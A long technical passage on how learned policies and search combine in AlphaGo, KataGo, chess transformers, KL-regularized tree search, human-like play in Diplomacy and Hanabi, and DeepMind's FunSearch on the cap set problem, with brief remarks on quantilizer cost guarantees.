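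No single search could have found such a sequence from scratch. The network started out random, and random play on an empty board produces a particular sequence of ten moves about once in 4 × 10²⁵ attempts. The whole three-day run had only about 1.6 trillion simulations, which would have been too few even if a great many sequences were equally good. The program got there in stages, with each generation of the network raising the probability of moves that the previous one had needed search to find. Silver and colleagues do not give the policy's probability for the new variation when the program first played it, so we don't know how many bits the search contributed at that point.

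The self-trained network also predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a network of the same design trained on human games (49% against 54%), yet it played much better. As it improved, its distribution of moves drifted away from the human one.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It used the same loss and ran 800 simulations a move. It updated one network continually instead of testing each new version against the best so far, and it scaled the noise to the number of legal moves in each game. It trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi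 program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues attributed AlphaZero's success with fewer positions to its network, which concentrated the search on promising lines. They also suggested that its tree search is less affected by evaluation errors than Stockfish's. Stockfish follows the best line for each side, so one badly misjudged position can decide the result, whereas AlphaZero averages over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel out.

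### Move 37 under a later policy

David Wu has since re-examined move 37 with a recent KataGo network, which gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2 bits of selection, compared with 13.3 under AlphaGo's model of human play, so the move is one of the network's ordinary candidates. The Go website AI Sensei had already found, in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), that KataGo would play the same move after one other exchange of stones.

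Wu thinks the move was good but not uniquely best. Both players had other options of about equal value, and stronger programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes over those few moves. Wu also doubts that brute-force search could have found the move, because it starts no sharp fight that a program could settle by calculation. The positions it leads to are easy to foresee, but it is hard to judge how useful the resulting stones will be over the next 50 to 100 moves, and neither people nor programs can do this by calculation alone.

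This fits the earlier estimate that the choice depended mostly on AlphaGo's evaluators. If KataGo's evaluation is right, restricting AlphaGo to conventional moves would have lost it very little in that position.

KataGo's 25% prior reflects earlier search, because KataGo learned its policy from the results of searches in millions of games. That training is why it can propose the move today without searching. In 2016, AlphaGo's search had to overcome a far lower prior. We cannot infer from KataGo's 25% how many simulations that took, or how far ahead of the next candidate AlphaGo's evaluators rated the move.

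Search had already helped train AlphaGo's value network by the time it played Lee. The published version's value network had learned from games played without search, but Silver and colleagues disclosed that the version used in Seoul had learned from fast games played by the full AlphaGo program, including its search, and that DeepMind had repeated this process several times. The value network's favourable evaluation of move 37 may therefore have reflected earlier searches, even though the policy was still a model of human play.

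A move with a prior of 25% may also be no better than one with a prior of 10%. Wu noted in 2019 that when all moves have the same value, simulations go to them roughly in proportion to their priors. Training the policy on those search results then does little to change the priors.

Replacing a quantilizer's base policy changes both what it can find and what its guarantee means. With KataGo's policy as the base distribution and q = 1, the quantilizer would play move 37 a quarter of the time. But the guarantee would then limit expected cost to a multiple of the average cost of KataGo's play, and the reason for trusting ordinary human behaviour would not apply to KataGo's play.

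KataGo's policy also proposes surprising moves other than Move 37 without search. Wu's 2020 post *Interesting top policy move*, written under the name lightvector, describes a position where the network gave 43% to a wedge between two opposing stones and 16% to its next choice. Another player, Uberdude, searched old professional games for the same pattern. In a game from 2002, the wedge was again the network's first choice, at 17%, though the professional had played elsewhere. In another game, the network ranked the wedge close behind a different move, which it gave 23%, and KataGo switched to the wedge after a short search.

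### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

KataGo's policy is much less reliable in positions unlike those it trained on. Igo Hatsuyoron is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the result if both sides play perfectly. Some early choices have effects 100 moves later, and people have spent years on the problem without settling it.

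In 2019, Wu reported on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that existing Go programs failed almost completely on the problem. They missed many of the key moves because the shapes were so unusual, and the fights were too finely balanced for general knowledge to be enough. The June 2019 version of KataGo also failed, although it was among the strongest open-source programs at ordinary Go.

The website devoted to the problem, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), compared such programs to patients who remember the distant past but can't form new memories. Searching during play does not change the network, so if it misjudges a type of position, it repeats the mistake in every branch where that type appears. A human who discovers the trick in one variation can use it in the next.

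Wu therefore trained KataGo on the problem itself for one week on 28 graphics chips. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. KataGo found the strangest move in the accepted solution, an awkward-looking one known as the guzumi, only in the last few days. By the end it had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found and suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two.

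KataGo had some human help. Five sixths of the games on the problem started from random positions in earlier human solutions or in lines that KataGo had preferred in the first days. Wu did not tell the program which moves people considered best, but these starting positions put it deep into variations that it might not have reached by itself. Wu left open whether KataGo would have succeeded if every game had started from the initial position.

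Even after this training, KataGo needed tens of thousands of simulations in some lines to settle on what seemed to be the right move, and its estimates in others were far off. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) concludes that the 2019 version played the guzumi too late. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) describes further training on the problem with newer networks from 2024 onwards.

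Problem 120 differs from move 37 mainly in how well self-play covers it. Ordinary self-play produces huge numbers of positions in which a move like 37 is worth considering, and hardly any that resemble problem 120. Without a relevant prior or a reliable evaluator, a search of ordinary length did not make up for the lack of similar positions. Doing so took a week of new searches, with the results trained into the network.

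### Chess without search

Chess gives a clearer test of how much search a network can absorb. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The largest, with 270 million parameters, scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2,299 against other programs.

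To make the training data, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 search every legal move for 50 milliseconds in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days, or 24 years. The trained network was still about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations. When all of its top five moves seemed certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

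*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) got better results from a network designed around the geometry of the chessboard. The network reached 2,374 when it played its policy's first choice and 2,466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move, on a scale that put the 270-million-parameter transformer at 2,299. It learned from games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, played against itself, searching 600 positions for each move. In early experiments, networks trained on games from two different Leela designs were almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the player being copied, including its search, mattered far more than the network inside it.

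Researchers disagree about what to call this level of play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses "grandmaster-level" for a Leela network that won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because nobody has tested these networks in slow games and online ratings run higher than face-to-face tournament ratings. They also cite evidence that Leela's networks have learned to look ahead internally, so "without search" means only that no program outside the network builds a tree of moves.

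Adding search still makes these networks much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) did the same for an engine trained on modest hardware. The studies use different rating scales, so only the AlphaZero and Leela rows can be compared directly.

| Program | Policy alone | With search | Gain | Search per move |
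|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations |
| 2026 self-play engine (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 simulations |

Ruoss and colleagues also rated players that used only the value network to compare the positions one move ahead. These players scored 215 points more than the policy for AlphaZero and 126 more for Leela. Full search added another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, so most of the gain came from looking further than one move. The gains from more search eventually level off. In the 2026 engine, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 points.

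Miłosz and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on search results could improve further without search. They had Leela's network play itself for 2,000 training steps, choosing each move directly from its policy and learning from the value network's evaluation of the next position. The best version gained about 17 Elo points. They then tested the retrained networks on 6,840 puzzle positions that the original network had got wrong.

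| Original probability of the correct move | Positions | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Training without search mostly promoted moves that the network already ranked second or third. It can only reinforce moves that the policy plays, and the policy seldom plays improbable ones. The runs were short, and a penalty kept the policy close to the original, so longer training might recover more. But a 5% move takes only 4.3 bits of selection, far fewer than move 37 took in 2016. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, by contrast, noise and the growing exploration bonus can lead the search to a move that the policy would almost never play. If that move scores well, a single search can give it a large share of the training target.

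## Tree search as optimization with a penalty for leaving the prior

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for how much of the final probability AlphaZero's search should give to a good move that the policy rated as very improbable. The paper shows that the search's simulation counts approximate the policy that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. But the form of this penalty hardly discourages very improbable moves once the search has tried them.

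### What the simulation counts approximate

For each legal move a, let P(a) be its prior, Q(a) the search's estimate of its value, and y(a) the probability that the new policy gives it. The policy that Grill and colleagues identified maximizes

Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(P‖y), where KL(P‖y) = Σ P(a)·log(P(a)/y(a)).

The weight of the penalty is

λ = c·√N / (|A| + N),

where N is the number of simulations, |A| the number of legal moves and c the exploration constant in AlphaZero's selection formula.

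A move's share of the simulations can be written as (1 + N(a)) / (|A| + N), which adds one imaginary simulation per move to avoid dividing by zero. The exploration bonus in the selection formula then equals λ·P(a) divided by that share. The derivative of the objective with respect to y(a) is Q(a) + λ·P(a)/y(a), which is almost the same as the selection formula. Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose share, if increased, would raise the objective fastest, and the shares gradually approach the policy that maximizes the objective.

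At the optimum, no move is more worth increasing than any other, so this rate has the same value α for every move. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the solution in this way, as the policy that makes all the totals of value and bonus equal. Rearranging gives

y(a) = λ·P(a) / (α − Q(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

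Once N exceeds |A|, the weight λ falls roughly as c/√N. With c = 1.25 and 250 legal moves, λ is about 0.027 after 1,600 simulations and 0.004 after 100,000. A longer search therefore moves further from its prior, whereas a quantilizer's q stays the same however long the agent computes.

Other selection formulas correspond to other measures of distance from the prior. In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) used this equivalence in reverse to add a prior to selection formulas that lacked one. The new formulas, which also account for how much a move's results vary, matched or beat the standard ones in Weichart's tests.

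### Why the direction of the penalty matters

KL divergence depends on which policy comes first. AlphaZero's search implicitly uses KL(P‖y), with the prior first. Language-model training usually uses KL(y‖P), with the new policy first. (Grill and colleagues call AlphaZero's direction "reversed", while Miłosz and colleagues call it "forward", so the formulas are safer than the names.)

Suppose a position has 250 legal moves. The usual move has a prior of 0.9999 and a value of 0, which means a 50% chance of winning. An improbable move has a prior of 0.0001 and a value of 0.1, which means a 55% chance. The other 248 moves have a prior of 0. With c = 1.25 and N = 1,600, λ is 1.25 × 40 / 1,850, or about 0.027.

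In AlphaZero's form, the two probabilities must satisfy

0.027 × 0.9999 / α + 0.027 × 0.0001 / (α − 0.1) = 1.

Here α must exceed 0.1, or the improbable move would have a negative probability. The first term, the usual move's share, is then at most 0.27. The improbable move must take the rest, about 73%, so α is just above 0.1.

For the language-model form, the objective is Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ·Σ y(a)·log(y(a)/P(a)). Its rate of increase with y(a) is Q(a) − λ·(log(y(a)/P(a)) + 1). Setting this equal for all moves gives

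y(a) ∝ P(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Multiplying the improbable move's prior by exp(0.1/0.027), or about 40, gives 0.004. The usual move has 0.9999, so the improbable one gets about 0.4% of the total.

The difference arises because each divergence averages over the policy written first. KL(P‖y), the direction AlphaZero uses, averages over the prior, where the improbable move has almost no weight, so it mainly penalizes taking probability away from the usual move. KL(y‖P) averages over the new policy, so it heavily penalizes putting probability on moves the prior rated improbable. Putting 73% on the improbable move gives a divergence of 1.3 nats in AlphaZero's direction and 6.1 in the other. Multiplied by λ, these become penalties of 0.035 and 0.166, so the gain of 0.073 in expected value justifies the change only under the first.

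The next table shows how much higher a move's value must be than that of its only rival for the move to receive half the probability, with the same λ.

| Prior of the improbable move | Lead needed, AlphaZero's form | Lead needed, language-model form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.053 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.25 |
| 1 in a million | 0.054 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.054 | 0.56 |

In AlphaZero's form, the lead in value hardly depends on the prior, but in the other form it grows by 0.019 for each additional bit of improbability.

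This matters for safety because a quantilizer's cost guarantee depends on the largest factor by which it can raise any action's probability. In the two-move example, AlphaZero's form raises the improbable move's probability by a factor of about 7,300, and the factor would be larger for a rarer move. The language-model form raises it by a factor of about 40, which is the limit for a lead of 0.1, however rare the move. But that limit grows with the lead, so if the evaluator wrongly gave a sufficiently rare harmful action a lead of 0.5, the factor could reach about 100 million.

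The language-model form also limits what an agent can gain. *GEM-MPC* (2026), a paper on planning for control, uses the fact that expected value minus the penalty can never exceed λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/λ) under the reference policy. In the two-move example, this bound is about 0.0001, although a move worth 0.1 is available. Training the reference policy on poor results from planning can lower the bound further.

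Miłosz and colleagues compared the two directions of the penalty by retraining Leela's chess network without search. The resulting players were about equally strong, but the one trained with the language-model direction concentrated its probability about twice as much and lost the hardest puzzle solutions that the other version kept. AlphaZero's direction allows moves that the original policy had nearly excluded, but it gives no reward for trying them.

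There are also practical reasons to use KL(y‖P) for language models. Calculating KL(P‖y) exactly requires the reference model's whole distribution at every step, which takes far more computation for a vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments than for a few dozen chess moves. Developers also want the penalty to keep the model near text that the reference model would produce, because a learned reward can be badly wrong elsewhere.

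### The search has to try the move first

The 73% figure assumes that the search already has the improbable move's value. An actual search has to try the move to estimate that value, and the low prior delays the first try, as it did for move 37. If both moves start with a value of 0, the first try comes after about 10,000 simulations, so after 1,600 the improbable move's share is still zero.

After the first try reveals a value of 0.1, every simulation goes to the improbable move, but it needs about 10,000 of them to match the usual move's count. Grill and colleagues list both problems among the weaknesses of simulation counts: the counts are slow to reflect new information, and some moves need a large budget "to be sampled even once".

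The noise that AlphaGo Zero added during self-play changes this. If noise raises the move's prior to 1%, the search tries it after about 100 simulations. By the end of a 1,600-simulation search, the move has about 69% of them, which is also what the selection formula would give if the value were known from the start. (The exact solution's 73% is slightly higher because of the imaginary simulations.)

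Grill and colleagues also built a version of the algorithm that calculates the exact solution and uses it to search, act and train. They tested it on a scaled-down MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment instead of being given the rules. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact version learned faster and scored clearly higher when each search had only 5 simulations, but the two versions were close with 24 or more. Most of the benefit at 5 simulations came from training on the exact solution, which fits the theory because 5 simulations spread over up to 18 actions make a crude training target.

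Frankston and Howard's 2026 algorithm distributes simulations in proportion to the prior and then applies the exact formula throughout the tree. Because the results do not affect where the simulations go, a GPU can evaluate many positions at once. Searches from a single position often ran more than 40 times faster than with the standard method. In Connect Four, Othello and Dots and Boxes, networks trained this way reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

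Chance decides whether the method tries an improbable move. With 1,600 simulations, a 1-in-10,000 move has about a 16% chance of receiving one, and if it receives none, its probability is set to zero. If the search tries the move and the evaluation is 0.1, the formula immediately gives it a probability of about 69% in the two-move example. The method finds rare moves more often than the standard search would, but it relies heavily on a single evaluation.

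### Holding search close to human play

If the prior imitates humans, a strong penalty should keep the search's moves human-like. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested how such a penalty affects playing strength. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of online players at particular ratings. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016.

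Jacob and colleagues ran AlphaZero's kind of search with only 50 simulations a move, using each human-trained network both to propose moves and to evaluate positions. They varied the exploration constant c, since a larger c means a stronger penalty. For each setting, they measured how often the search's first choice matched the human's move, and how well the search scored in 1,000 games against the same network without search. The chess figures below are for the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999. The values of λ are c/√49, because Jacob and colleagues dropped the imaginary simulations, which would distort such a short search.

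| c | λ | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: score against network alone | Go: human moves matched | Go: score against network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

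Search made the program stronger and better at predicting human moves for values of c down to 1. With search, the program matched fewer human moves than the network alone only at c = 0.5, where the difference was less than one percentage point.

The likely reason is that humans also look ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves reproduces this imperfectly. The gains were larger for stronger players and in longer games, which supports this explanation. The best setting raised accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100 and by 1.1 points for those around 1900. Among the stronger players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in 15-minute games with 15 extra seconds per move.

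Some of the improvement in strength came from avoiding the network's worst moves. In the main test, both players drew moves at random from their policies, so the network sometimes played a move it rated poor. When both players chose their most probable moves more often, the chess score at c = 10 fell from 72% to 62%. At c = 0.5 it stayed at about 95%, so the search did more than remove random blunders when the penalty was weaker.

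These results show how much search adds to imitation, but not how much the human prior reduces playing strength, because Jacob and colleagues did not play their programs against superhuman ones. They found that KataGo's own networks, trained by self-play, matched at most about 43% of professional moves, about 15 percentage points fewer than the human-trained network. The search could not have reached KataGo's style of play by itself, partly because its evaluator had also learned from human games.

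The program also could not have found a move like move 37. In a search of 50 simulations, a move with a prior below about 2% normally gets no simulations, whatever the value of c, so a 1-in-10,000 move is effectively excluded. The experiment therefore shows that a mild optimizer can improve considerably on human imitation by choosing better among moves that humans often consider, but it does not test the value of the rare moves that such an optimizer misses.

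### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues also studied a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Ordinary tree search does not work for simultaneous moves, so they wrote an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each player's policy towards orders that would have done better, with a penalty of λ·KL(y‖P). The KL divergence here has the same direction as in the penalty used for language models.

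In each game, one copy of the program played against six copies of the human-imitation network, so it would earn 14.3% of the points on average if it played as well as they did.

| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

With the penalty weight λ set to 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored about 1.5 times an equal share. With λ = 0.001, it scored more points than search without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human orders. Good play in Diplomacy depends on anticipating the other players, so it helps to model them as behaving much like humans. Against a varied pool of opponents, the advantage over unpenalized search was smaller, 32.9% to 31.3%.

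Jacob and colleagues reported that the exact form of the penalty did not matter much for their purposes. This is compatible with the two-move example. The two directions differ most on very improbable actions, and their Diplomacy search excluded those actions even without a penalty, because it considered at most 30 orders per player, drawn from those the human policy rated most likely.

They also proved that the program's average KL divergence from the human policy eventually falls to at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. This is a weak safety guarantee. If rewards run from 0 to 1, λ = 0.001 allows a divergence of up to 1,000 nats.

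Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, shows more clearly what a moderate penalty preserves. Players give each other hints under strict limits, and groups develop conventions about what a hint means. Jacob and colleagues again used the language-model form, with two copies of the program playing together. Values in Hanabi cover a much wider range than in the other games, so useful settings of λ are larger.

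| λ | Human moves matched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| No penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |

Search with λ = 2 scored higher than search without a penalty and stayed almost as human-like as pure imitation. Each copy assumed that its partner would follow the human policy, and this assumption was more accurate when the penalty kept both copies close to that policy. The researchers examined the games and found that the penalized search kept the human strategies and signalling conventions while avoiding many mistakes, especially those that lose all the points. Much of the imitation network's low score came from sampling its moves at random from its policy, and it scored 19.7 when it always played the move it rated most probable.

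### Later work, 2024 to 2026

The finding that a little search helps predict human moves has held up, although the gain can be tiny. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, a chess program that searches longer where a human would probably think longer. Search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 55.7% to 55.9%.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) used Jacob and colleagues' method to simulate human users while training AI assistants. The simulated users' policy gave zero probability to any action the search had not tried, although real people sometimes took such actions, so the researchers had to modify it to keep every action possible. Jacob and colleagues had encountered the same problem in chess and Go, and had avoided it by using Grill and colleagues' exact solution.

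A penalty for leaving the prior can also protect a search from its own errors, which makes it useful even when safety is not a concern. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces. When the researchers removed the penalty for departing from the program's move network, the search became much weaker than the network alone, because the search had learned to exploit peculiarities of the network that other opponents did not share.

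Two papers from 2026 apply such penalties during training rather than during search. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* trains a driving policy through 20 billion steps of self-play, with a penalty, in the same direction as AlphaZero's, for departing from a policy that imitates human drivers. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for two-player games that needs no tree search during training, because a network estimates the value of each move directly.

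*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates the human prior from the search. Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, selects its 16 most probable moves. Stockfish evaluates them, and a small third network combines the two sources to predict what a human will play. The improvement over Maia-3, measured by the probability given to the human's actual moves, was under 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800 but about 22% for those above 3000. The improvement was particularly large where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw that the human had avoided.

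Carlson also found that the human's move was among those 16 candidates in 99.9% of decisions by players rated 2500 to 2800, and in 99.7% of decisions by players rated above 3000. This is a loose restriction, since 16 is roughly half the number of legal moves in a typical chess position. Still, even the strongest online players nearly always chose a move that a model of human play ranked fairly high, and their calculation mostly helped them choose better among those candidates.

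## FunSearch: millions of sampled programs

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, applied to mathematics a combination already used in games: a learned policy and a search. Its policy is a large language model that writes short computer programs, and its evaluator runs each program and measures the result exactly. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch to improve two records in a well-known open problem. Stronger systems have followed, including AlphaEvolve, but FunSearch's developers published unusually detailed evidence of what each part contributed.

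### The cap set problem

In the card game Set, every card has four features (number, colour, shape and shading), each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can be laid out without containing a set.

The cap set problem is the same question for any number of features. A point in dimension n is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their numbers in each position are all equal or all different, which happens exactly when the three numbers add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. The largest cap sets in dimensions 2 to 6 have 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 points, and in higher dimensions nobody knew the maximum.

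In dimension 8 there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512. Checking every set of 512 points would be infeasible, because there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ such sets (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *X-evolve*).

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with dimension. In a high dimension n it is roughly Cⁿ, where C is a constant of at most 2.756. A cap set of s points in dimension n shows that C is at least s^(1/n), because one can combine copies of it in higher dimensions. The 112-point set gives a lower bound of 2.195, but the new 512-point set gives only 2.181, so this record did not improve the bound on C.

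The best bounds came from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into much larger ones. An admissible set consists of lists of length n. Each list has w nonzero entries, and no two lists have them in the same positions. Any three lists must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a nonzero number. A full-size set, written I(n,w), uses every possible choice of positions, so I(15,10) has 3,003 lists. Fred Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) had used this approach to raise the bound from 2.2174 to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. FunSearch raised it to 2.2202.

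### How the loop works

A human first writes a skeleton, a program that is complete except for one function. For cap sets, the skeleton calls a function named "priority" to score every point. It then goes through the points from the highest score to the lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a line. The first version of "priority" returns 0 for every point, and the language model is used only to write better versions.

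The evaluator runs the finished program and counts the points in the resulting set. The skeleton never adds a point that would complete a line, so every set it builds is valid. This makes the evaluator more reliable than AlphaGo's value network, whose estimate of a position could be wrong. The evaluator also scores a set of 480 points higher than one of 470, so the search can improve in small steps.

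FunSearch stores the working programs in ten separate populations, called islands, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an island at random and selects two of its programs, strongly favouring high scores and mildly favouring short code.
2. It puts both in a prompt, in order of score, as versions 0 and 1 of the function, followed by an empty version 2.
3. The language model writes four different completions of version 2.
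4. The evaluator scores each completion, discards any that fail or take too long, and adds the rest to the same island.

Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

The first step strongly favors high-scoring programs. Under the published formula and settings, a group of programs that scores one point higher than another is at least 22,000 times as likely to supply the next example. Zhai and colleagues noted that a program with a sudden jump in score can have a more than 99% chance of selection, which can keep the search stuck near that program. The islands limit this problem because a program that dominates one island does not immediately affect the others.

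The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code. Its weights stayed fixed, so FunSearch improved the model's proposals by changing the examples in the prompt. AlphaGo Zero instead improved its proposals by training its network on search results.

### How often it succeeded

Only 4 of 140 runs produced the 512-point cap set. At that rate, a team that tried five runs would have had an 87% chance of missing it.

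Admissible sets were easier, and three of five runs found a full-size I(12,7), which raised the bound on C to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged. They wrote a new skeleton that considered only sets with this symmetry, and two of five runs using it found a full-size I(15,10). A larger set of 237,984 lists, though not full-size, raised the bound to 2.2202.

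The new skeleton made the search far smaller. For I(15,10), the original skeleton would have had to rank about 3.1 million lists. By my count from the published code, the symmetric one ranks 2,432 patterns and generates the remaining lists by rotation. FunSearch did not find I(15,10) without this symmetry restriction.

A run for I(15,10) took about two million programs. The researchers estimated that repeating it with StarCoder, an open-source model, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

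Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, obtained the scores of the best run from the developers. In Davis (2024), *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, they appear as distances from the full 3,003 lists:

| Calls to the language model | Lists missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The first 840 calls closed 60% of the gap. About 95% of the calls went into finding the last 75 lists.

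### Removing one part at a time

In the supplement to the FunSearch paper, the researchers changed one part of the system at a time and ran each version five times on I(15,10).

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One example per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: every prompt is the initial one | 0 of 5 |
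| No skeleton for the priority function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The success counts alone are weak evidence. If two versions were equally good and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from the complete system 22% of the time by chance. The scores are more informative, and removing evolution or the skeleton lowered them most.

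Without evolution, the model wrote many programs from the initial prompt and the researchers kept the best. This best-of-n method did much worse than the complete system, which used the same model, skeleton and evaluator. Both produced a similar number of programs, so most of the difference must come from building on earlier results.

Without a skeleton, the model had to write code that put all the candidates in order, instead of a function that scored one candidate at a time. The rest of the procedure was the same, so this small amount of human framing made a large difference. In the slides for his talk *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*, Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, calls the permitted programs a very restrictive class because they score every point in advance and cannot adjust to what is already in the set. More human input did not always help; starting from priority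 functions that Ellenberg had chosen brought no improvement.

The single-island runs found large sets but never a full one. This is consistent with the best run's slow finish, since a search that settles on one family of programs can improve quickly at first and then get stuck.

StarCoder did slightly worse than Codey but still found sets large enough to beat the previous bound on C. The system therefore needed a competent code-writing model, but not a particular one. Zhai and colleagues found the same with their later system on a related problem. Models with 7 billion to 400 billion parameters all reached the best known result, except for one small model that followed instructions poorly. The 7-billion-parameter model needed the fewest calls on average.

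The random version replaced the language model with a procedure that inserted, deleted and altered operations in the code. The researchers had tuned it with some of FunSearch's best programs in mind, so it had an unusual amount of help. Its runs still levelled off at least 240 lists short of the full set after more than 50 million programs. FunSearch's best run passed that point before its 88,548th call, with less than one five-hundredth as many programs, so the learned policy made a large contribution. The random version did better than the researchers had expected, which they took as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolution contributed.

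As with AlphaGo, credit for these results cannot be divided into percentages. The language model produced useful changes far more often than random editing did, but it needed the evolutionary loop to accumulate them and the skeleton to turn them into valid sets.

### Why the counts do not give a base probability

The best run found the full I(15,10) after 1,732,100 calls. This count doesn't imply that the winning program had a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million under the language model, or 20.7 bits of selection, because the calls were not independent draws from one distribution. Each prompt contained programs that had won earlier rounds, so by the end the model had to improve on two nearly perfect functions, which is a very different task from improving on one that returns 0.

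Suppose a winning program requires ten changes, and the model makes each one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 when prompted with the previous version. A loop that keeps every improvement needs about 10,000 samples. If the model had to make all ten changes at once, and their probabilities multiplied, the chance would be 1 in 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. The sample count would then understate the program's rarity under the initial prompt by a factor of about 10²⁶.

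The count of 1.7 million programs can also make the last step look harder than it was. Many of those programs came from islands that were stuck or that FunSearch later wiped. The model might have written an equally good program once in a few hundred attempts when given the prompt that led to the winning one.

The sampling settings limited the model, at each token (a word or piece of a word), to the most likely options that together held 95% of the probability. A program containing any token outside that set therefore had a probability of exactly zero under that prompt. The same program could become possible if a later prompt contained an example that made the token likely enough to be included.

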